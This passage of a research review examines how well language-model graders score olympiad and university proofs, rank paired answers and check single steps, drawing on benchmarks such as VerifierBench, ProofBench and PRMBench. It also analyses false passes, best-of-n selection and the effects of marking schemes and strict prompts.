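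The researchers then built a grader called RefGrader, which works in five stages. It groups known solutions to the problem by approach, finds the group closest to the proof, and breaks a solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps. It then divides the seven points among those steps to make a marking scheme, and grades the proof with it. The next table compares the single prompt with two versions of RefGrader. One uses only the matching reference solution, while the other also writes a marking scheme that awards points for intermediate results, regardless of how the proof reaches them.

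| Method | Mean error, MathArena | Within 1 point, MathArena | Mean error, shortlist | Within 1 point, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Reference solution only | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

On the MathArena proofs, nearly all of the improvement came with the marking scheme. With it, the grader could separate proofs that deserved a 0 or 1 from those with real progress, which the single prompt could not do reliably. Using more computation to average repeated runs of the single prompt gave no consistent gain.

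All of the methods, even the single prompt, did quite well at separating the 6s and 7s from the rest of the MathArena proofs. ProofAutoGrader called 98 Almost proofs Correct, but it was grading a different set of proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had few proofs with grades from 2 to 6, so their judge mostly had to tell complete proofs from hopeless ones. A judge that gives hopeless proofs a 3 can still do that. They also grouped 6s and 7s together, so their result doesn't show whether a judge can tell a near miss from a perfect proof.

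### Flaws planted in olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 newer and older models on proofs with a wider range of flaws. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. If an error was in a basic part of the argument, the solution also lost the points that depended on that part. This produced 48 solutions, including a few with no errors. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems.

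The table shows results for single runs in which the models received a reference solution and the marking scheme. The first row compares the two experts with each other.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.76 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
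| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.1 | +3.1 |

No model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when the researchers took the most frequent of 16 grades. The best models' errors were about twice as large as the difference between the two experts' scores. Eighteen of the 20 graders gave scores that were too high on average.

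The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between the models and the experts. The 48 solutions come from only six problems, with eight solutions to each. If a grader's errors on solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the set contains about as much information as 15 independent solutions.

Removing the reference solution and marking scheme lowered the best weighted kappa to 0.53 and made several models much stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with and without extended reasoning, went from over-scoring by more than a point to under-scoring by about half a point. Three DeepSeek graders also gave lower scores, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning went from scoring 2.1 points too high to 2.5 points too low.

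The low-end inflation in RefGrader's single-prompt test would suggest the opposite. The reason may be that the researchers made each flawed solution from a correct one. Much of the flawed solution probably still resembles the reference, and a judge that compares the two may give credit for the resemblance. A model's own failed attempt is less likely to look like the reference. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test.

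The reference solution and marking scheme did not help every model. Two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts slightly better without them. In the cases the researchers examined, smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made up content.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to correct the generosity with a method called MABGrader. The model first writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks a grade and rates how fair that grade's defence is. In round $t$, it picks the grade $g$ with the highest value of

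$$\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the average rating of grade $g$ so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the model has rated it, and $c$ controls how much the method favours grades it has rarely tried. The researchers used 16 rounds, of which the first eight try each grade once.

With Gemini 3 Pro, MABGrader achieved a weighted kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary grades, and reduced over-scoring from 1.4 points to 0.3. With Qwen3.5-27B, kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57, but grades went from 1.8 points too high to 1.0 too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not over-score to begin with, gained almost nothing. Requiring a judge to consider an argument for a low grade may help most when it would otherwise give a high one.

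### False passes on university-level proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can check proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Its test set, VerifierBench, has 888 proofs written by language models. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training labelled each one valid or invalid. Reviewers read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would repair. A proof with only recoverable errors could still count as valid.

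To find hard cases, the researchers had the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times, and they kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The results therefore apply to proofs that are hard to grade, and error rates on ordinary work would probably be lower. Here are six of the 11 graders.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
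|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

Even GPT-5.5 passed more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62% of them. In the last column, graders get credit only if their explanation also matched the experts' analysis. By that standard, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had a faulty or incomplete explanation. A grader may correctly reject a proof even though it objected to a harmless step and missed the error that makes the proof invalid.

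GPT-5.5, one of the strict graders, rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of them, it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a serious error. It noticed a real feature of the proof but misjudged how much it mattered, as the judges of school mathematics in *RealMath-Eval* often did.

The researchers sorted the invalid proofs that two of the graders passed by the type of error.

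| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 74 | 152 |
| Structure: incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy: misreading the problem or proving the wrong thing | 11 | 34 |
| Assumptions: unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | 1 | 5 |
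| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Reasoning and structural errors account for 88% of GPT-5.5's false passes and 84% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's. Kong and colleagues conclude that models struggle when they have to examine the whole argument instead of checking each step on its own. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because these errors might be the most common in the test set. If 88% of all the invalid proofs had reasoning or structural errors, a grader that missed every type of error equally often would produce the same figure.

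GPT-5.5 missed 68% fewer strategy errors and 58% fewer structural errors than Intern-S2-Preview-35B, but its advantage was smallest on reasoning errors, where it missed 51% fewer. This comparison is only suggestive. The researchers chose the proofs partly because Intern-S2-Preview-35B was unsure about them, which may have made its number of missed errors unusually high.

### Accepting a proof only after eight passes

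The same researchers needed a more reliable grader for their own proof-writing benchmark. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs, rewarding it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. The trained model was too quick to reject proofs, so they added about 1,200 examples of valid proofs, which models had produced by repairing flawed ones. They then had the model check each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if it passed every check.

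On 94 proofs held out of training, the unanimity rule raised the verifier's rejection rate for invalid proofs from 77% to 85%, while its acceptance rate for valid proofs fell only from 81% to 79%. GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the invalid proofs in the same set but accepted only 63% of the valid ones.

These changes are small because the verifier usually reached the same verdict on a proof all eight times. If its verdicts had been independent, the rule would have caught almost every invalid proof, since the chance of missing a flaw eight times would be $0.23^8$, or less than one in 100,000. It would also have accepted only $0.81^8$, or about 19%, of the valid proofs. Repetition catches flaws that the verifier notices only occasionally, but 15% of the invalid proofs still passed all eight checks.

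### The most persistent error

Graders make their largest errors in points when they inflate the scores of weak proofs, for example by giving a 3 to a worthless one. This should be the first concern for anyone who uses an unaided judge to measure partial progress. But the inflation depends heavily on the set-up. RefGrader's marking scheme removed much of it, and ProofAutoGrader, which had a reference solution and guidelines, was too harsh on weak proofs instead. The collapse of the middle grades also depends partly on the set-up, because the grader had only four scores available.

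False passes on plausible proofs are harder to remove. They occurred both in the olympiad tests, where graders had reference solutions, and on VerifierBench, where they did not. Every model that Kong and colleagues tested accepted at least a quarter of the invalid proofs. False passes are the main failure for anyone who needs to know whether a proof is correct, because inflated grades for worthless proofs seldom reach the pass mark.

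Newer models have improved in both respects, though unevenly. When given a marking scheme, GPT-4o over-scored the flawed olympiad solutions by 3.1 points and GPT-5 by 1.0. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weighted kappa on the same solutions from 0.23 to 0.63. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at both accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones, so the improvement was not simply a result of stricter grading. But Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the olympiad experts no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

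Skill at writing proofs does not guarantee skill at grading them either. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, but it rejected fewer invalid proofs than any other grader in the test. On the 31 doctoral-level problems where Kong and colleagues could compare both abilities, better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof writing and a combined measure of grading accuracy was only 0.21.

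## How graders perform when ranking answers or checking single steps

Many uses of a grader require only a choice between answers. Reward models learn from such choices, and best-of-$n$ selection picks one answer for every prompt. A proof worth 5 out of 7 is easy to compare with a proof worth 0 but hard to compare with one worth 6. Small differences in quality therefore make ranking hard, much as partial correctness makes scoring hard. A typical case is a correct solution paired with a nearly correct one, where the grader has to notice the one flaw that separates them.

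The reward-model formula in the first section is an example of the Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta$ is the strength of answer A minus that of answer B, the probability that a judge or a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

When two answers differ in strength by $\Delta=3$, the better one wins 95% of the time, but when they differ by $\Delta=0.2$, it wins only 55% of the time. Researchers estimate these strengths from the judge's choices, so two answers that win equally often against each other have equal strengths by definition. A fair test of a judge therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge's own choices.

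The formula also implies a limit on how closely any judge can agree with people. Suppose people prefer the better answer 55% of the time. A judge that always picked the better answer would match one person's vote 55% of the time, and two people would match each other only $0.55^2+0.45^2$, or 50.5%, of the time. When $\Delta=3$, these figures are 95% and 91%. Low agreement with people on close pairs is therefore weak evidence against a judge.

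### Accuracy and the size of the gap

The best-known early test is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Six models, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 questions in the MT-Bench benchmark, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The paper reports that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Brocai and Becker point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that GPT-4's disagreements with people were mainly about close pairs, on which people also disagreed.

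*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5. The test used prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-5 first scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. It then compared answers side by side. On 3,662 pairs that had tied despite different reference scores, it chose the answer with the higher reference score in 66% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 94% of those with the largest. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg doesn't establish that people gave them, so these figures may not measure agreement with people.

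Easy pairs can make a judge look much better than it is. In the same dataset, each prompt also had one deliberately bad answer. Including these answers raised the correlation between GPT-5's separate scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other answers.

Brocai and Becker tested newer small judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often it chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs closest in the teachers' ratings and the quarter furthest apart. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's overall ranking and the teachers'.

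| Judge | Same choice, closest pairs | Same choice, furthest pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

A judge's consistency sets an upper limit on its accuracy. If one text in a pair is better, a judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once. GPT-5.4-mini did this on 34% of the closest pairs, so at least 17% of its verdicts on them were wrong. On the furthest pairs, at least 2% were wrong.

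Because people also struggle with close pairs, a judge can get worse on them and still match a person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge with people on how persuasive arguments were, a task on which two people agreed only 56% of the time. The judge's score relative to a human baseline stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 whether the gap between two arguments was small or large. However, the study defined that gap by the judge's own earlier ratings, so people may not have considered the "close" pairs close.

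Reward models also learn small differences less easily than large ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) widened the gaps between answers' scores under a known reward without changing their order. Models that learned from the widened scores ordered answers more accurately, especially the pairs that had been closest. The advantage shrank with more training data, so more comparisons can partly make up for small differences.

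### When errors on close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because swapping two neighbours barely changes it. In their tests, Gemma-3-12B was less consistent than GPT-5.4-nano on close pairs but produced a better ranking. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest. They also simulated several judges that agreed with human choices equally often, and those that made more of their errors on distant pairs produced worse rankings.

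The argument is convincing for texts that vary smoothly in quality, but less so when a small difference decides whether an answer is usable. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) notes that the crucial distinctions in reasoning are between correct solutions and plausible near misses. Preferring a 6 to a 7 lowers average quality by one point, but if only the 7 is a valid proof, someone who needs one gets an invalid proof. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

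Selection among similar answers is a direct test of this ability. Landesberg measures it by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $Q$ is the average quality of the answers picked by that method. Choosing among four answers by its separate scores, GPT-5 recovered only 21%. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

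Comparing answers directly sometimes helps. When GPT-5 had to choose between two answers, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%, mostly by removing ties. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers per prompt, its recovery was 12%, down from 26% with separate scores. Separate scores also did better in a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

### Graders that do worse than guessing

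A small difference in quality between two answers can reduce a grader's accuracy to the level of guessing, but no lower. A grader that does worse than guessing must favour some feature of the worse answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes results for six reward models trained with a variant of the Bradley–Terry method. They chose the better answer in 81% to 91% of the pairs labelled easy, but in only 32% to 41% of those labelled hard, where guessing would average 50%.

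Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found a similar reversal in mathematics. They showed judges, all open models from 2024, two models' worked answers to the same question and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. The four best judges recognised more than 95% of cases where both answers were correct, but had the most trouble when both were wrong. When only one answer was correct, the best judge on each of the three datasets was right 69% to 80% of the time.

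Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on which model wrote the correct answer. When it came from the model with the higher overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts were almost always right in some comparisons. When it came from the weaker model, judges were often right less than 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four possible verdicts. Stephan and colleagues infer that judges tend to select wrong answers from stronger models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of style, such as part-of-speech patterns.

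Style may not be the whole explanation. A question that a weak model gets right and a strong model gets wrong is unusual, and it may mislead strong models in particular. The judge, often a fairly strong model, could be misled in the same way. In some of the wrong verdicts, the judge may also have accepted both answers instead of choosing the wrong one.

Either explanation would make fluent near misses hard to judge. A strong model's near miss is well organised and most of its steps are correct. A judge influenced by style would find it convincing, and a judge that shares the model's blind spot would miss the mistake. The study checked only final answers, so it can't show how much of the reasoning in the wrong answers was sound. A tester could separate the two explanations by rewriting both answers in the same style and checking whether the judge's preference changes.

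A judge can make the right choice for reasons that would mislead it when a response is only almost right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for short advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second response, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 chose the second response and cited both faults. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but it praised the emoji and a heading that labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. The same reasoning would have favoured that response even if the label had been false. The best of 19 models reproduced only about 40% of the experts' reasons, although some of the models' other reasons may have been valid.

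### Step-level reward models

Grading each step separately splits a fluent solution with one mistake into several correct steps and one wrong one, which could in principle avoid the problem. To train a step-level reward model, developers need solutions with labelled steps. In PRM800K, a widely used collection, people labelled the steps of each solution up to the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the model reads the problem and the solution so far, then estimates the probability that the reasoning is still valid. This method treats each estimate as a separate training example.

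*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, a tendency the paper calls overcredit bias. The table shows error rates on PRMBench, a benchmark for grading single steps. GPT-4o is a general model, and the other models in the table were built to check steps.

| Grader | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps failed |
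|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

Four of the five are lenient, but GenPRM-7B fails almost half of the correct steps, so overcredit is not universal.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A model trained on these labels learns that most steps are correct. When it has no evidence either way about a step, its best estimate is a 73% chance that the step is correct, which passes a 50% threshold.

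This can only be part of the explanation. Gan and colleagues mention that the developers of the Qwen model generated their labels automatically, so the proportions in PRM800K may not apply to it. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the Qwen model further on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, using the standard method. Balancing the labels alone did little to remove the model's existing bias, as the share of wrong steps it passed fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%.

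Their remedy, PRISM, changes the training method as well. It gives the model two possible next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}},$$

which penalises the model when the incorrect step scores higher than the correct one or nearly as high. To create more incorrect steps without human labelling, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and presents it too early. For example, it might state the root of a quadratic equation before the algebra that leads to it. The model trains first on pairs that are easy to separate and then on harder ones.

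PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen model passed from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps that it failed from 4.3% to 12.7%. The improvement depended on the type of flaw. On PRMBench, the model's score for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular reasoning, rose from 52.1 to 59.7, but its score for soundness stayed at 71.0. Training on premature steps probably teaches a model to notice steps that are out of place more than steps that are false. PRISM also discards pairs in which the model initially scores the incorrect step higher, and these may include the most deceptive near misses. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first error, the combined score changed by less than a point on two sets of problems and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on a set of olympiad problems.

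The extra false fails add up over a long solution. Suppose a ten-step solution passes only if every step passes, and the grader's errors are independent. The original Qwen model would pass 65% of correct solutions and 47% of those with one wrong step. After PRISM, it would pass 26% and 14%. The ratio between the two pass rates is higher after PRISM, but the grader would reject about three quarters of the correct solutions. A system that combines step scores like this needs a more lenient threshold for each step when solutions are long.

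Labels that stop at the first error also cannot teach a model what happens when a later step corrects it. Gan and colleagues address this by having the model estimate two probabilities for each step $t$: $a_t$, that the step breaks valid reasoning, and $b_t$, that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$v_t=v_{t-1}(1-a_t)+(1-v_{t-1})\,b_t.$$

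If a solution has a 20% chance of being valid and the next step appears to correct the error, with $a_t=0.05$ and $b_t=0.7$, the probability that it is valid rises to 75%. When Gan and colleagues used this method to guide a search for solutions, results were on average 5.6% better than with the Qwen model.

### The effect of choosing from many answers

A grader that rarely passes flawed work can still return it often when it searches many answers for one that passes. Suppose every candidate is flawed and each has an independent probability $f$ of a false pass. The probability that at least one of $n$ candidates passes is

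$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If $f$ is 10% and there are 16 candidates, the probability is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%, so a grader that correctly rejects nine flawed answers in ten still accepts at least one on about four problems in five. With 4 candidates the probability is 34%, and with 64 it is 99.9%. Near misses raise $f$. GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the invalid proofs in the difficult university-level test by Kong and colleagues, and at that rate the probability would be 72% with only 4 candidates.

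These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent. If all the candidates for a problem had the same flaw, and the grader either always missed it or always caught it, the probability would stay at 10% regardless of the number of candidates. Real candidates fall between these two cases because they often share mistakes but also have different flaws.

When some candidates are correct, false passes limit how much selection can help. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct and $m$ the rate of false fails. If the grader picks at random among the answers it passes, then with many candidates the probability that its choice is correct approaches

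$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}.$$

If 10% of candidates are correct, $f$ is 10% and the grader never fails a correct answer, the limit is 53%. Reducing $f$ to 1% raises the limit to 92%. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that if there are no false passes, false fails only slow the search, because a correct answer will eventually pass. If there are false passes, false fails also lower the limit. For example, if the grader with an $f$ of 10% also failed half of the correct answers, its limit would drop from 53% to 36%.

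Selecting the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose 16 essays all deserve 60 out of 100, and a grader's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will average about 69, even though the grader has no bias. If one essay deserves 65 instead, the grader will score it above any given other essay 76% of the time, but above all 15 others only about 26% of the time. The grader will therefore usually pick a weaker essay, although it will pick the best one about four times as often as random choice would.

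## Why graders misjudge flawed work and what corrects it

A grader can pass a flawed proof because it can't solve the problem, because it fills in a missing step without detecting the gap, or because it detects the flaw but treats it as minor. These causes can produce the same grade, but they need different remedies, and correcting one can make another worse.

### Judging progress on an unsolved problem

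To give partial credit, a grader has to know how much of the solution is missing. Mahdavi and colleagues, who built RefGrader, argue that this requires the grader to be able to finish the attempted proof by the same method, even if it can solve the problem another way.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's ability to answer a question relates to how well it grades answers to that question. Experts labelled 1,200 model-written answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Judges agreed with the experts much less on questions they could not answer themselves, and an expert-written reference answer restored much of the agreement. Judges' own answers were a poor substitute. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts on pairs of answers had a kappa of only 0.16 for the questions it had got wrong. The experts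 failed any answer that contained an error, so the study doesn't measure partial credit.

Ma and colleagues' ProofBench dataset has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs, one per problem from each of three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and five experts used the schemes to grade the proofs from 0 to 7, while allowing for other valid methods. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

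The researchers then gave six judges the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
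| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without either document, o3 scored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. The lower limit of the scale can't explain an error that large, because even on proofs worth 0, an unbiased grader would need random errors with a standard deviation of more than four points to average 1.7 points too high. On proofs worth 5 to 7, the two documents raised o3's scores by an average of 0.8 points. Without them, o3 scored weak proofs too high and strong proofs lower than it did with the documents, as one would expect of a grader that can't tell how close a proof is to complete.

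Some of the improvement comes from learning the experts' conventions, because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, it became less accurate. A reference solution contains the mathematics but not how points are allocated, so the fall from 1.68 to 1.33 is a better estimate of how much o3 gained from seeing a solution.

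Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made all six judges more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been slightly too strict with the scheme alone, but increased the average error of the other five. Having a step written out in the solution may make a judge more likely to accept a sketchy version of it. For judges other than o3, this is a reason to test the marking scheme on its own before adding a solution.

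The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five o3 runs, each given both documents. It was the judge in the best-of-16 test described in the first section, where it closed 78% of the gap between a correct-or-incorrect verifier and perfect selection. Without the marking scheme, o3 did much worse at selection.

A later test on the same 29 problems suggests that much of the verifier's disadvantage came from ties. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RefGrader's, averaged 32 judgements of each proof, which turned yes-or-no verdicts into a fine scale. Scores from 0 to 7 then had no consistent advantage in finding a correct proof, though they still led to proofs with higher average grades. Only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 or more, so on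 the rest the graders could only look for the best failed attempt. Partial-credit scores help find that attempt, but it is no use to someone who needs a valid proof.

Reference material also helps less with pass/fail decisions. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-5 check 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed this. A marking scheme can help a grader judge how much an unfinished proof has achieved, but the grader still has to notice a false step in a proof that looks complete.

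### Repeating the error or filling the gap

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how verifiers miss such steps. It describes two failures of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and reports the same patterns in the other models tested. In one, the model repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and judged it valid. In the other, it made up a justification that the proof lacked and accepted the proof as if the justification had been there.

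The second failure could easily occur with the induction proof from the first section. A grader might check for itself that the formula correctly gives 1 when $n=1$, then read on without noticing that this check is missing from the proof. A grader that knows more mathematics can fill more gaps, so graders that are better at solving problems could even fail this way more often.

Naik and colleagues selected 140 incorrect proofs from IMO-GradingBench to find out whether GPT-OSS-120B could detect the errors it missed. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each proof, using the reference solution and grading guidelines, and the researchers inspected 15 of the descriptions. A coding agent, Claude Code, then repeatedly rewrote the grading prompts so that they covered as many of the errors as possible.

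The result was a set of 12 prompts. One has the verifier name the premises of every step and check that the conclusion follows. Another has it test each stated lemma against simple counterexamples. A third uses the verifier's tendency to fill gaps by having it repair the proof, then reject the proof if the repair required specific changes. For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to find the error that GPT-5 Mini had described.

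The model could therefore recognise most of these errors when given the right prompt. But 137 out of 140 overstates the accuracy of a usable verifier, because the researchers developed the prompts on these same proofs and counted a proof as a success if any of the 12 prompts worked. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so rejecting every proof that failed under any prompt would reject at least that many.

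Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of prompts for actual grading. They run a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accept a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. For Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, this raised balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs all agreed also rose, from 77% to 92%, though any voting system would produce some of that increase.

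The ensemble reduced both false passes and false fails, so it did more than make the verifier stricter. However, the main results count a proof as correct only if it scored 7. If a verifier finds a trivial slip in a proof worth 6 and reasonably passes it anyway, that counts as an error, just as overlooking a fatal flaw does.

### Stricter prompts

Telling a grader to be strict is a much simpler remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's accuracy can change either because it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or because it has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. If $H$ is the share of flawed work that a grader rejects, $F$ is the share of correct work that it rejects, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, then

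$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

A higher $d'$ means that the grader separates flawed from correct work better. A lower $c$ means that it rejects more of everything.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues compared three prompts for the verifier Qwen3-30B on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. They used equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Their published precision and recall imply the following rates.

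| Prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | 25% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Proof-specific | 56% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Strict, step by step | 92% | 84% | 0.36 | −1.20 |
| Proof-specific, after training | 90% | 83% | 0.32 | −1.11 |

The strict prompt made the verifier reject nearly everything without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones ($d'$). Training the verifier on expert verdicts had almost the same effect. The fall in $d'$ is less certain than the change in strictness, partly because there are only 19 problems and partly because some solutions with right answers may contain bad reasoning that a strict grader should reject.

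The strict prompt was more useful on a separate set of 204 proofs. It produced about 80% fewer false passes than the proof-specific prompt, but it accepted only 87% of correct proofs, down from nearly 100%. Training also helped on these proofs. The researchers suspect that it mainly taught the verifier to recognise features of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, without improving its mathematical reasoning. That would explain why the gain from training did not carry over to the numerical problems.

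The same strict prompt worked badly for stronger models in the tests by Naik and colleagues. With it, most models passed almost no flawed proofs, but GPT-5.2 rejected so many correct ones that its balanced accuracy fell by 27 percentage points.

Strict instructions have a similar effect on partial credit. Ma and colleagues told judges either to apply the marking scheme literally or to accept equivalent steps. The literal instruction reduced the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.34 to 1.23 points and that of o4-mini from 1.37 to 1.27, because both had been too generous. It increased o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10. All three judges became slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. This suggests the instruction corrected the average level of the scores but did little to help the judges recognise which proofs were better.

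Changing the wording of a judge's instructions isn't a reliable way to control its strictness. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges accepted an answer if the probability they assigned to "Yes" was above a threshold. With the default threshold, they accepted 62% to 87% of answers. Reducing acceptance to 35% required a threshold between 0.97 and 0.998 for most judges, so they rejected many answers that they rated as probably correct. Telling a judge to say "Yes" only if it was certain did not give the same control as adjusting the threshold.

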